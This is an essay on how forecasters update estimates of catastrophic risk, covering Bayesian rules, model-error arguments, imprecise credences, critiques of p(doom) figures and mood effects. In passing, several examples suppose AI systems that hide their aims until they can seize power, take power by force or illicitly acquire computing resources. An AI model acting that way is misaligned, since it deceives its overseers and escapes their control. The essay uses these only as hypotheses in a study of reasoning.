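This rule is called *Jeffrey conditioning*. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a nuclear state has put its forces on alert. They put the chance of nuclear war this year at 5% if the forces are on alert and 0.2% if they aren't, which makes 0.68% overall. A garbled radio report raises their credence in the alert to 60%. Their credence in war should rise to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0.2%, or 3.08%. If the report had made them certain of the alert, q would be 1 and their credence in war would be 5%, as under conditionalization.

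Someone still has to choose q, and the same report shouldn't move everyone to 60%. Going from 10% to 60% multiplies the odds by 13.5, so a colleague who started at 30% and trusts the report equally should move to 85%. Rigidity can also fail. If the report came from an official who was audibly panicking, the panic may be a sign of war whether or not there is an alert, and then the 5% and the 0.2% need to change as well.

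### Arguments and old evidence

Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the difference, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour described a difficulty this poses for Bayesians, called the *problem of old evidence*. If a person is already certain of some evidence E, then P(H given E) is the same as P(H) for any hypothesis H, so E can't raise their credence in anything.

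Another philosopher, Daniel Garber, answered that the physicists had instead learned that the theory implies the shift. The usual laws of probability don't allow for learning this, because they give every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Garber relaxed them so that a person can be unsure whether one claim implies another and can treat finding out like any other evidence.

The same idea applies to a forecaster who has heard an argument about catastrophe but hasn't checked it. Suppose they think the argument has a 20% chance of holding up, and would put the risk at 21% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Their current estimate is therefore 5%. Working through the argument will move that estimate to 21% or 1%, although nothing in the world has changed. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is still 5%, so the forecaster has no reason to expect that thinking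 harder will make them more worried.

A valid argument also doesn't determine which belief should change. Imagine someone who is 80% confident in each of three premises and 5% confident in a catastrophe, then notices that the premises together imply the catastrophe. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most 60%, so they should be at least 40% confident in the conclusion. They can raise the 5%, or they can decide that they trusted the premises too much. To stay at 5%, they would have to lower their average confidence in the premises to about 68% or less. Either change could be reasonable. People who feel that a clever argument "must be wrong somewhere" are making the second one, and ideally they then look for the weak premise.

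Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, treats such cases as a general challenge for Bayesians. A philosopher may consider three claims for a long time, suddenly see how they are related, and change their credences without any new evidence. A Bayesian can correctly say that this is irrational by an ideal standard, since an ideal reasoner would have seen the connection at once, but that is not much help to someone who has only just seen it.

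### Possibilities that nobody had considered

*Awareness growth* is coming to consider a possibility one had not thought of before. Conditionalization can only move credence among possibilities that a person already recognises. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed *reverse Bayesianism*, the rule that when new possibilities appear, the probabilities of the old ones should stay in the same ratios.

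Suppose a forecaster puts existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 1%, from a pandemic at 2%, and no catastrophe at 97%. Then they read for the first time about bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise, and decide to give that danger 1%. The old possibilities share the other 99% in the same proportions, which puts nuclear war at 0.99% and a pandemic at 1.98%. The total risk rises from 3% to just under 4%. This rule preserves the ratios between the old possibilities but doesn't determine whether the new danger deserves 1% or 0.001%, which is usually what people disagree about.

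Keeping the old ratios can also be a mistake. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner was supposedly working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Somebody then suggests a possibility you hadn't thought of, that they were planning your surprise party. This should lower the probability of an affair relative to that of an ordinary friendship, even though you have learned nothing more about where anyone was.

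A forecaster can handle this kind of case by asking what they would have thought before seeing the evidence. Suppose they had put the chance that a neighbouring state was planning an attack at 1%. They then saw its troops mobilise, which they thought 80% likely if it was planning an attack and 2% likely otherwise, so they raised their estimate to 29%. A colleague now mentions annual exercises, which would also make a mobilisation 80% likely. If the forecaster would have given an exercise a 10% chance before seeing the mobilisation, redoing the calculation lowers the estimate to 7.6%.

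Mahtani's counterexamples are harder to deal with. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You think it equally likely to be either of them, until it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the other, somebody is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. If you give the new possibility 20% in each case, the sensible results are:

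| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The singer | Landlord 50%, Bob 50% | Landlord 40%, Bob 40%, another tenant 20% |
| The coin | Heads 50%, lion 50% | Heads 50%, lion 30%, Stonehenge 20% |

When you become aware of a third possibility, the ratio between the probabilities of the landlord and Bob stays the same in the tenant example, but the ratio between heads and the lion changes in the coin example. Both cases begin with two equally likely possibilities and add a third, so Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction on the rule could give the right answer in both. She thinks the answer depends on people's existing attitudes towards possibilities they aren't consciously considering. For example, discovering another tenant would barely surprise you in what looks like communal accommodation, but it would astonish you in a small flat you had visited for years.

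Forecasters face the same choice when they hear of a new route to disaster. Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% and has only imagined AI systems seizing power by force. They then read about a gradual loss of human influence and give it a 2% probability. If they reached 5% by judging how likely a forcible takeover was, the case is like the singer example, and their total should rise to almost 7%. If they took the 5% from a survey about AI catastrophe of any kind, the case is more like the coin example, and their total should stay at 5%, with 3% left for a forcible takeover.

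Economists and philosophers have tried to repair the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised it to allow for discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating two stages, in which an agent first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their credences to it. Others include a catch-all possibility, "something I haven't thought of", from the beginning, which is easy to do. A forecaster who had kept 1% for unknown causes of catastrophe could take the credence for mirror-image bacteria out of that 1%, so their total wouldn't rise every time somebody described a new danger.

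### When the calculation may be wrong

People can also change an estimate by asking how likely it is that the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a safety report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability that a reader needs is then:

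P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the reader's estimate. The possibility that the argument is sound adds about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

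A smaller calculated figure would make almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. With the same two chances of 1 in 1,000, a reader of that figure should also estimate the risk at about one in a million. A second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first would help. Ord and colleagues praise a paper on the collider co-written by Mangano for giving three arguments in sequence, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail.

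A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety argument for the Brookhaven collider took about 30 steps to put one of the risks below two in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

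Experts have made such errors even when they knew the stakes were high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues also fault Brookhaven's safety case for treating Earth's survival as evidence, which Tegmark and Bostrom later tried to correct. If Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence, their correction was a mistake. Either way, competent people published a faulty argument about whether an experiment could destroy the planet.

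If the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative figure is higher, so the possibility of error should raise the estimate. For the same reason, someone who has calculated that catastrophe is 99.99% likely should lower that estimate after considering that they may have made a mistake. An error in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as higher, so such estimates barely move. An error term large enough to double a risk of 0.001% would raise a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

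The weak point is P(X given not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. To show how much this matters, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Geneva collider, and that only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they say that few people would claim to know it that well. But a flaw in a safety argument only takes readers back to the estimate they would have made without the argument, which for most experiments would be very low, because the flaw isn't evidence of danger. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems equally likely to do so.

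They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and that readers should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the weighted average would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate.

### From 3.38% to 17.42%

Liam Robins, a mathematics student in Washington, has published enough detail about his estimates to show how much of a large change came from new evidence and how much from a new method. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, went through 11 claims that sceptics make about AI risk, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon. He gave most of them a probability and combined these into an estimate of 30.63%. He then multiplied that by three numbers that he called Bayes factors:

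- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom had failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) thought the risk was very low
- 0.6, because AI developers and top officials seemed to think that things would be fine

Their product is 0.09, which brought his estimate to 2.76%. Within weeks he read research by Anthropic on misaligned AI agents and lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. His model soon gave 37.5%, and his overall estimate was 3.38%.

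Multiplying a probability by a Bayes factor is a mistake, because the factor applies to the odds. A probability of 37.5% is odds of 0.6, and multiplying those odds by a factor of 0.09 gives 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. The error becomes much worse at high probabilities. If Robins's model had made doom certain, his method would still have given 9%, as a commenter called Jason noticed the day after the first post appeared.

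In July 2025, the podcast host Liron Shapira questioned the three factors in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. During the conversation, Robins relaxed them to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7 and raised his estimate from 3% to 8%. Some of what persuaded him was information new to him, such as a warning from a former White House security official, but most of it was argument. The change doesn't seem to have lasted, since he later described his estimate as having risen from 3.38% and didn't mention the 8%.

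*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, August 2026) gives a model estimate of 42.2% and an overall estimate of 17.42%. The year's evidence had made Robins more confident that human-level AI was coming by 2040 and less confident that intelligence makes a system moral. But it had made him more optimistic that people would stop a misaligned system in time, because recent incidents had given them warning. Together, these changes raised his model's odds by a factor of about 1.2.

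Robins's overall odds rose by a factor of six, so the remaining factor of five came from changes to his method. In 2025 his discounts had cut the model's odds to about a seventeenth. The same cut would have reduced 42.2% to about 4.1%. Instead, he dropped two of the three discounts and replaced the third with an average that gave superforecasters a 60% weight. He says that most of the increase came from changing his model rather than from new evidence.

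### Correction or rationalization

Changing method can be rational, but it is also the easiest way to reach a number one already wanted. Before his first post, Robins had believed the risk was between 1% and 5%, and his calculation gave a figure in the middle of that range. He raised the possibility of confirmation bias himself. When Shapira asked for his intuitive estimate, he gave 3%, the same as his calculated one. Robins said his intuition agreed with the three factors because he had already been thinking along those lines.

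That may be so, but in 2026 he recalled that the model's figure had "seemed far too high" and that he had therefore reduced it. Jason had guessed in 2025 that he would have picked different factors if his model had given a different result. A feeling that a model's output is too high can be good evidence that the model is wrong, and a forecaster may reasonably act on it. But a forecaster who has adjusted the figure to fit the feeling can't then treat the match between them as evidence that the figure is right.

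Someone who adopts a new method should do so for reasons they would accept even if it moved the estimate the other way. By that standard Robins was right to abandon multiplication, since a procedure that can't give more than 9% whatever the evidence is clearly faulty. His reasons for dropping individual discounts are mixed. He dropped the discount for failed prophecies partly because most past prophets of doom had no expertise in what they were warning about, which is a fair criticism of the reference class. But he also dismissed the idea that humanity's survival is evidence, which is the anthropic-shadow inference that Thomas and Crisford reject.

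Robins decided that he had been naive to read the silence of developers and officials as reassurance, as a commenter who worked in government had told him in June 2025. He adds that they are no longer silent, citing a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to help pace AI development. These two reasons support different changes to his estimate. If insiders are poor judges, both their silence and their alarm should count for little, and removing the discount is correct. But if they are good judges, he was right to be reassured in 2025, and their alarm should now push his estimate above what his model gives. Robins only removed the discount, which fits the first reason better.

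His revision therefore looks more like a correction than a rationalization, though it could have produced a number other than 17.42%. If he had only dropped the two discounts and kept multiplying by 0.2, he would have reached 8.4%. He got from 8.4% to 17.42% by changing how he used the superforecasters' estimates, and he calls the weight he chose largely arbitrary.

### When to abandon an old number

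Under the limits on rises and falls, a person whose estimate was 3.38% should have seen at most a 19% chance of it ever reaching 17.42%. Carlsmith says Robins should not have held his new estimate down for that reason, because the limits assume that people's earlier estimates had taken future evidence into account, and few people's had.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a dialogue in which one person demands to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other, pressed for a number, says one in 10⁵⁰ and then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner calls this irrational, because a good Bayesian would have seen less than a one-in-a-billion chance of ever raising the estimate that much. But the person was only trying to express "very low" with the first number, not stating a considered belief that included expectations about the future, so holding them to the exponent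 is uninformative.

Carlsmith thinks estimates of AI risk are worth debating, but he advises against protecting them. A sceptic who once put the risk at one in 5 million might, after some frightening demonstrations, find 20% reasonable. They may be tempted to settle on something much lower because the evidence since then hasn't been surprising enough to justify such a jump. If the old number was far too low, this keeps part of the mistake. Carlsmith, who had more than doubled his own estimate from 5%, would rather say "oops" and admit the error. He gives the same advice to people who are nearly certain of doom and then see signs of hope. He suspects that embarrassment and group loyalty stop people from changing their minds more often than respect for their earlier reasoning does.

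He adds that a past self may have known something that the present self has lost sight of. A person who can name an error in the old estimate, such as multiplying where they should have averaged, can discard that estimate completely. If they merely feel differently this month, they have two conflicting judgments, and the newer one isn't automatically better.

Admitting error is also open to abuse, since any failure to update properly can be passed off as a correction. Corrections, like updates, should have an expected average of zero. Someone who has corrected their estimate five times, always upward, may be looking for mistakes only when the number seems too low. Written reasons make corrections much easier to check. Because Robins published his three factors along with his 3.38%, he and his readers could argue about each one a year later.

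## Ranges of probability and refusals to give a number

Robins's estimate of 17.42% depends on the largely arbitrary 60% weight he gave to superforecasters. With a weight of 50% he would have reached about 22%, and with 70% about 13%. His evidence therefore seems to support a range better than any single figure. Some philosophers think that when there is little evidence, a person's belief should itself be a range. Some critics think that nobody should put any number on the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe.

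### Sets of probabilities

An *imprecise credence* is a state of belief that consists of a set of probabilities instead of one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The person believes whatever the whole committee agrees on and has no settled view where the members disagree. For example, if every member thinks a pandemic is more likely than a nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, so does the person.

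When evidence arrives, we update each probability in the set separately by conditionalization. Suppose the probabilities of a catastrophe are 1%, 5% and 20%, and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of catastrophe. They rise to 3.9%, 17% and 50%. One such finding widens the range, but five independent findings of the same strength would narrow the original range to between 91% and 99.6%.

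The philosopher James Joyce argues that thin evidence requires a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* presents the argument with three urns of 100 marbles each. The first holds 50 black marbles and 50 white ones, so the chance of drawing black is 50%. The second holds only black and white marbles in an unknown ratio, and the third holds marbles of unknown colours. The principle of indifference gives 50% for the second urn. For the third, it gives 50% if one divides colours into black and not black, but 1 in 11 if one uses the eleven basic colour terms of English. Joyce thinks any precise number for the second or third urn would mean acting on evidence one doesn't have.

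Ranges might also help with the doomsday argument, which draws a nearly certain conclusion from a prior that expresses ignorance. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, proposes that Bayesians use imprecise credences to avoid drawing such conclusions from a lack of knowledge.

Defenders of precise credences answer that two people can give the same probability but differ in how much new evidence would change it. Under Laplace's rule, someone who knows nothing about a coin starts at 50% for heads and moves to 67% after seeing one head. Someone who has seen 50 heads in 100 tosses is also at 50%, but one more head moves them only to 50.5%. Carr (2019) argues that precise credences, together with uncertainty about what the evidence supports, can replace imprecise ones. A forecaster could therefore report 5% and add that a little new evidence would change it.

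### A range that never narrows

Some ranges are so wide that no evidence can narrow them, a problem philosophers call *belief inertia*. Suppose someone claims to know nothing about a catastrophe, so their range includes every probability between 0% and 100%. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises 5% to 17% and 96% to 99%, but it also raises 1.3% to 5%. Every probability that moves is replaced by a lower one in the same way, so the range stays the same.

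In Vallinder's example, a coin of unknown bias lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Most people would then be confident that it is close to fair, but someone who began with the full range of probabilities still has the full range for the next toss. Joyce accepts this, and writes that you "cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some earlier view of what the data would show.

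Vallinder proves that leaving out the extreme starting values doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every member starts between 10% and 90% for heads. One of them may still reason as though they had already seen 5,500 heads and 1,000 tails, and so start at 85%. The 1,000 real tosses bring this member down only to 80%. Other stubborn members cover the rest of the original range.

It would help to exclude the members that barely respond to evidence. If no member could start out as though it had already seen more than ten tosses, the range after the experiment would be 49.5% to 50.5%. But the limit of ten is a personal judgment, and people like Joyce adopted ranges to avoid going beyond the evidence. Vallinder argues that anyone who keeps strictly to that motive will face inertia in almost all their beliefs. Seamus Bradley replies that a large class of imprecise credences avoids inertia. Both views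 allow that a forecaster with a range of 1% to 20% can learn perfectly well if the members roughly agree on what each finding means, but a forecaster who gives a range of 0% to 100% is in effect refusing to learn.

### Evidence that widens a range

Evidence can also turn a precise credence into a range, which philosophers call *dilation*. In Roger White's example, you know nothing about whether a claim X is true. Somebody writes X on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, then paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, you are exactly 50% confident of heads. The coin lands with X facing up, which means it landed heads if and only if X is true. Your credence in heads must now equal your credence in X, which ranges from 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if the other side had landed up.

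This can happen with estimates of catastrophic risk too. Suppose two committee members both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but disagree about what an emergency law on AI would show. One thinks such a law is 80% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 20% likely if not, because only frightened officials would pass it. The other reverses the figures, believing that governments that act in time avoid the disaster.

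| Member | Before | If the law passes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the law as a sign of fear | 5% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Sees the law as a sign of control | 5% | 1.3% | 17% |

Whatever happens, the committee goes from exactly 5% to a range of 1.3% to 17%. White thinks this violates the Reflection principle, since the person holds a single number now but knows they will soon have a wide range. Defenders reply that every member obeys the principle, because each one's possible later credences average 5%, and that the shared 5% had concealed a disagreement. This reply seems right, but it means a narrow range isn't always a sign of good evidence. Giving up numbers wouldn't remove the problem. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that a similar loss of opinion affects people who only judge which of two claims is more likely.

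### Accounts without probabilities

Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking theory*, from the 1980s, replaces probabilities with grades of disbelief. A claim that a person doesn't disbelieve has rank 0, and higher whole numbers mean firmer disbelief. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a rank of 3, then sees a warning sign that has rank 0 if a catastrophe is coming and rank 1 if not. The updating rule lowers the rank of catastrophe by the difference, to 2. After three such independent signs the rank reaches 0 and the person has no opinion either way, and after a fourth they believe that the catastrophe will happen.

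Ranks behave roughly like odds on a logarithmic scale, so evidence adds to or subtracts from a rank, whereas a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds. The theory describes well how a worry can grow for a long time before it becomes a belief. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend on a danger of rank 2, because ranks can't be used as weights in an average.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends a different system that keeps numbers but separates evidence for a claim from evidence against it. For example, if you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the *Belief* that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The *Plausibility* is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

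An expert who puts extinction at 25% could mean very different things in this system. They might have 25% certainty of extinction and 75% certainty of survival. Or they might have 0.1% certainty of extinction, 0.3% certainty of survival, and no knowledge about the rest, since 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. The Plausibility of extinction is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is, and how strong the evidence against it is.

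A growing worry would raise Belief without changing Plausibility. Someone who starts in total ignorance has a Belief of 0% and a Plausibility of 100%. A report that supports catastrophe to degree 10% raises Belief to 10%, and a second, independent report of the same strength raises it to 19%. So this person can learn from the reports, whereas updating a full range of probabilities from 0% to 100% would leave it unchanged.

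The system has its own difficulties. Lohn derives a probability by dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the certainties of catastrophe and safety. This would give the same person a probability of 100% after the first report, since they have no evidence against catastrophe. The rules for combining experts' estimates can also give different results. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they treat the remainder as ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%, but if they assign it to safety, the combined Belief is about 4% under one rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give strange results and that they are also attempts to quantify the unknowable.

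### Rival theories with the same history

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, criticises precise estimates on Bayesian grounds. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks would reach nearly the same value from the available evidence. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, unlike the chance of an asteroid impact, where astronomers agree about how orbits work and routine observations bring their estimates together.

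Two theories can fit the past equally well and still predict different futures. One might be that AI systems will hide their aims until they can seize power, and another that institutions will keep them under control. If everything observed so far is equally probable under both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and only their priors can make one theory more probable than the other.

The author thinks the prior depends on a person's framework, which works like a programming language. Some theories take less code to write in one language than in another, and each extra bit of code halves a theory's prior probability. Suppose the dangerous theory is five bits shorter than the safe one in the first language and five bits longer in the second. The prior odds of the dangerous theory are then 32 to 1 in the first language and 1 to 32 in the second. If the probability of catastrophe is 50% under the dangerous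 theory and 1% under the safe one, people who use the first language estimate the overall risk at 49%, and people who use the second estimate it at 2.5%.

New evidence may not bring the two estimates together, because one event can move them in opposite directions. In the essay's example, an AI model finds many unknown security flaws. Someone who expects AI to outpace human control becomes more worried, while someone who expects warnings to bring regulation becomes less worried. If such events are common, the gap between the estimates grows and shrinks instead of closing.

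The paper's last argument is about the phrase "permanent loss of humanity's potential". A loss is permanent if, after some point, humanity never recovers. However long a simulated future runs, humanity could still recover after it stops, so no finite record can confirm the loss. Any rule that sorts futures into doom and not doom after a finite time must misclassify some of them, and people with different frameworks will choose different rules.

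This is a difficulty for the widest definition of existential catastrophe, but not for the question of whether 10% of humanity will die within five years, which a finite record can answer. Even when a loss would be permanent, forecasters can have evidence without proof. For example, they can judge that a dictatorship without rivals is very unlikely to fall, although nobody can watch it last forever.

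A reader replied in the comments that ordinary knowledge already distinguishes between the theories. The reader gave the example of aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor, and who see one the size of the Moon approaching. They could predict the result from physics and geology. People who argue about AI likewise appeal to what they know about algorithms, economics and politics, and a patient enough reasoner could use that knowledge to settle the question. The author answered that the aliens agree on the mechanism, while people who argue about AI don't, and that facts don't help, however many there are, if both theories predict them equally well.

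The answer is correct about theories that make identical predictions, but few real ones do. According to the essay, even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. But a theory that put the risk at 1% a year would have given that record a probability of about 0.004%, so the record would nearly refute it. Only a theory in which the danger comes at some later step would survive. The essay's remedy is for rivals to name an observable event beforehand, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and to agree on which way it should move their estimates. If they can do that, the likelihood ratio for that event isn't 1. The essay makes a good case that present evidence leaves a wide range of probabilities, but it doesn't show that future evidence can't narrow that range.

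### Meaningless, unreliable or misleading

In the autumn of 2026, several writers objected after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Critics of such numbers make three claims that need different answers: that the numbers are meaningless, unreliable, and misleading to listeners.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls the prediction meaningless and describes p(doom) as "a hunch with a percent sign". Such estimates have meaning even though they aren't based on measurements. Someone who puts extinction by 2036 at 10% and extinction by 2050 at 5% has contradicted themselves, which they couldn't do if the numbers meant nothing. Shendruk also makes a more serious objection about reliability, arguing that averaging baseless numbers gives another baseless number.

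Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make the fullest case that such estimates are unreliable. They accept in principle that unique events can be given probabilities. But they argue that a forecaster can justify an estimate from past cases, a trusted theory, or a record of good judgment, and that all three fail for AI extinction. In their view, no past event resembles it closely enough, and no theory describes it the way physics describes an asteroid impact.

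A good record on ordinary questions, such as elections, doesn't help either, because it can't show whether someone's 1% should have been one in a million. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Under another rule, it would take about a trillion.

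This is a strong reason not to defer to any one estimate, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. The two authors suspect that selection and group pressure push estimates of AI risk upwards. Even if they are right, the size of the error is as hard to establish as the risk. They prefer forecasts of nearer events, such as the economic effects of AI. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly accepts estimates of how often current alignment techniques fail, but objects to turning such findings into a "15% chance of extinction".

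A number can mislead even if the person who gives it has reasoned well. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people who hear "10%" from a senior researcher assume it is an expert's estimate based on data. Listeners also interpret the same figure very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts.

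Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks whether exchanging such estimates is a good way to start a conversation about AI. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they had not considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or laptops. A p(doom) may be equally unhelpful to someone choosing a regulation.

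These objections are to announcing a number, and a person can still use one privately. Gold grants that probabilities help people compare and update their beliefs, but he would rather they warned the public in words. Words mislead too, because one listener may take "a serious risk" to mean 1% and another 50%. Harford himself credits the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock with noticing that vague predictions let experts escape accountability. Stating a number with the event, the date and the main reasons avoids more confusion than giving a bare number or a vague warning.

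### Acting without a number

People who refuse to give a number still have to act, and their actions often imply one. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a $10 billion measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. On average, the measure pays for itself if the probability without the measure is above 1%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the probability is lower, even if no official has named a figure.

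Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that governments have other reasons to hold back. They think a state shouldn't impose large burdens on people without a justification those people could reasonably accept, a principle of legitimate government that can hold at any probability of catastrophe. They also favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That claim compares the probability of catastrophe under two policies, and it is harder to examine because they refuse to quantify those probabilities.

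A range is sometimes enough to decide. The measure is worth buying if the whole range is above 1%, and not if the whole range is below 1%. A range that includes 1% leaves the question open. Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, argues that ranges guide action badly. Take two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. But someone whose range for heads is 0% to 100% can't tell whether either bet is worth accepting alone, so they may refuse both. Some decision rules for ranges forbid refusing both, as Elga later acknowledged. People with wide ranges should at least judge their precautions together, because several precautions of doubtful value may have a clear benefit when combined.

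A person without a numerical probability can still estimate the likelihood ratio of new evidence and work out how high their earlier credence had to be to justify a decision. If a precaution is worth buying when the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, their earlier credence only had to be above about 0.25%. Many people who couldn't choose between 2% and 20% would readily agree that theirs was above 0.25%.

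People who refuse to give a number lose a way of catching their own mistakes. Someone who writes down 5%, reads ten articles about the same incident and ends at 98% can see that something has gone wrong, but they may never notice if they only become "a bit more worried" after each article.

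## How mood and emotion change estimates of risk

People sometimes raise their estimates of the probability of a catastrophe after a bad week, even though they learned nothing about the danger. Psychologists have studied how feelings affect judgments of risk since the 1980s, mostly with familiar dangers such as illness and terrorism. Applying their results to nuclear war or AI requires some extrapolation, and several of the best-known findings look weaker now than they did at first.

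### Moods from unrelated causes

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked students to estimate how many people die each year from various causes. Students who had first read a newspaper-style story about one person's death, for example from leukaemia or in a fire, gave higher estimates than those who hadn't. The estimates rose about as much for unrelated causes as for similar ones, although Johnson and Tversky had expected the leukaemia story to affect mainly the estimates for similar diseases. A happy story lowered estimates for all causes. A single death is almost no evidence about national death rates, so the estimates should hardly have changed.

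In 2000, David DeSteno and colleagues found that sad people rated sad events as more likely, and angry people rated events that would make them angry as more likely.

In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people answer hard questions by consulting how they feel about the subject, often overlooking that the feeling has another source. In one of their experiments, interviewers telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather, which presumably reminded them why they felt low.

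Later research has cast doubt on the weather result. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) examined survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine studies of mood and life satisfaction and mostly found small effects or none. People may still treat moods as information, but an ordinary mood probably changes their judgments less than the early experiments suggested.

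Mood can also change how much risk people accept without changing how likely they think a bad outcome is. Alempaki and co-authors ran experiments with more than 1,900 participants and found that reminders of good or bad experiences had no systematic effect on risk preferences, but participants who felt better took more risks. A cheerful person who supports a dangerous experiment may therefore give the same probability of disaster as a gloomy person who opposes it.

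### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but the psychologists Lerner and Keltner reported in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and angry people made optimistic ones. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. In *Beyond valence*, they proposed that fear and anger have different effects because each emotion comes with its own way of interpreting events. Frightened people see events as uncertain and beyond anyone's control, while angry people see them as certain and controllable, and both carry these interpretations over to unrelated questions.

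*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, by Lerner and colleagues, reports how emotion changed Americans' estimates of risk after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*, the researchers first surveyed a national sample nine days after the attacks. Eight weeks later they showed half of the same people a news clip chosen to frighten them and the other half a clip chosen to anger them, then surveyed them again. The results cover 973 people aged 13 to 88. Fear raised their estimates of risk and anger lowered them. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60–80% of that gap.

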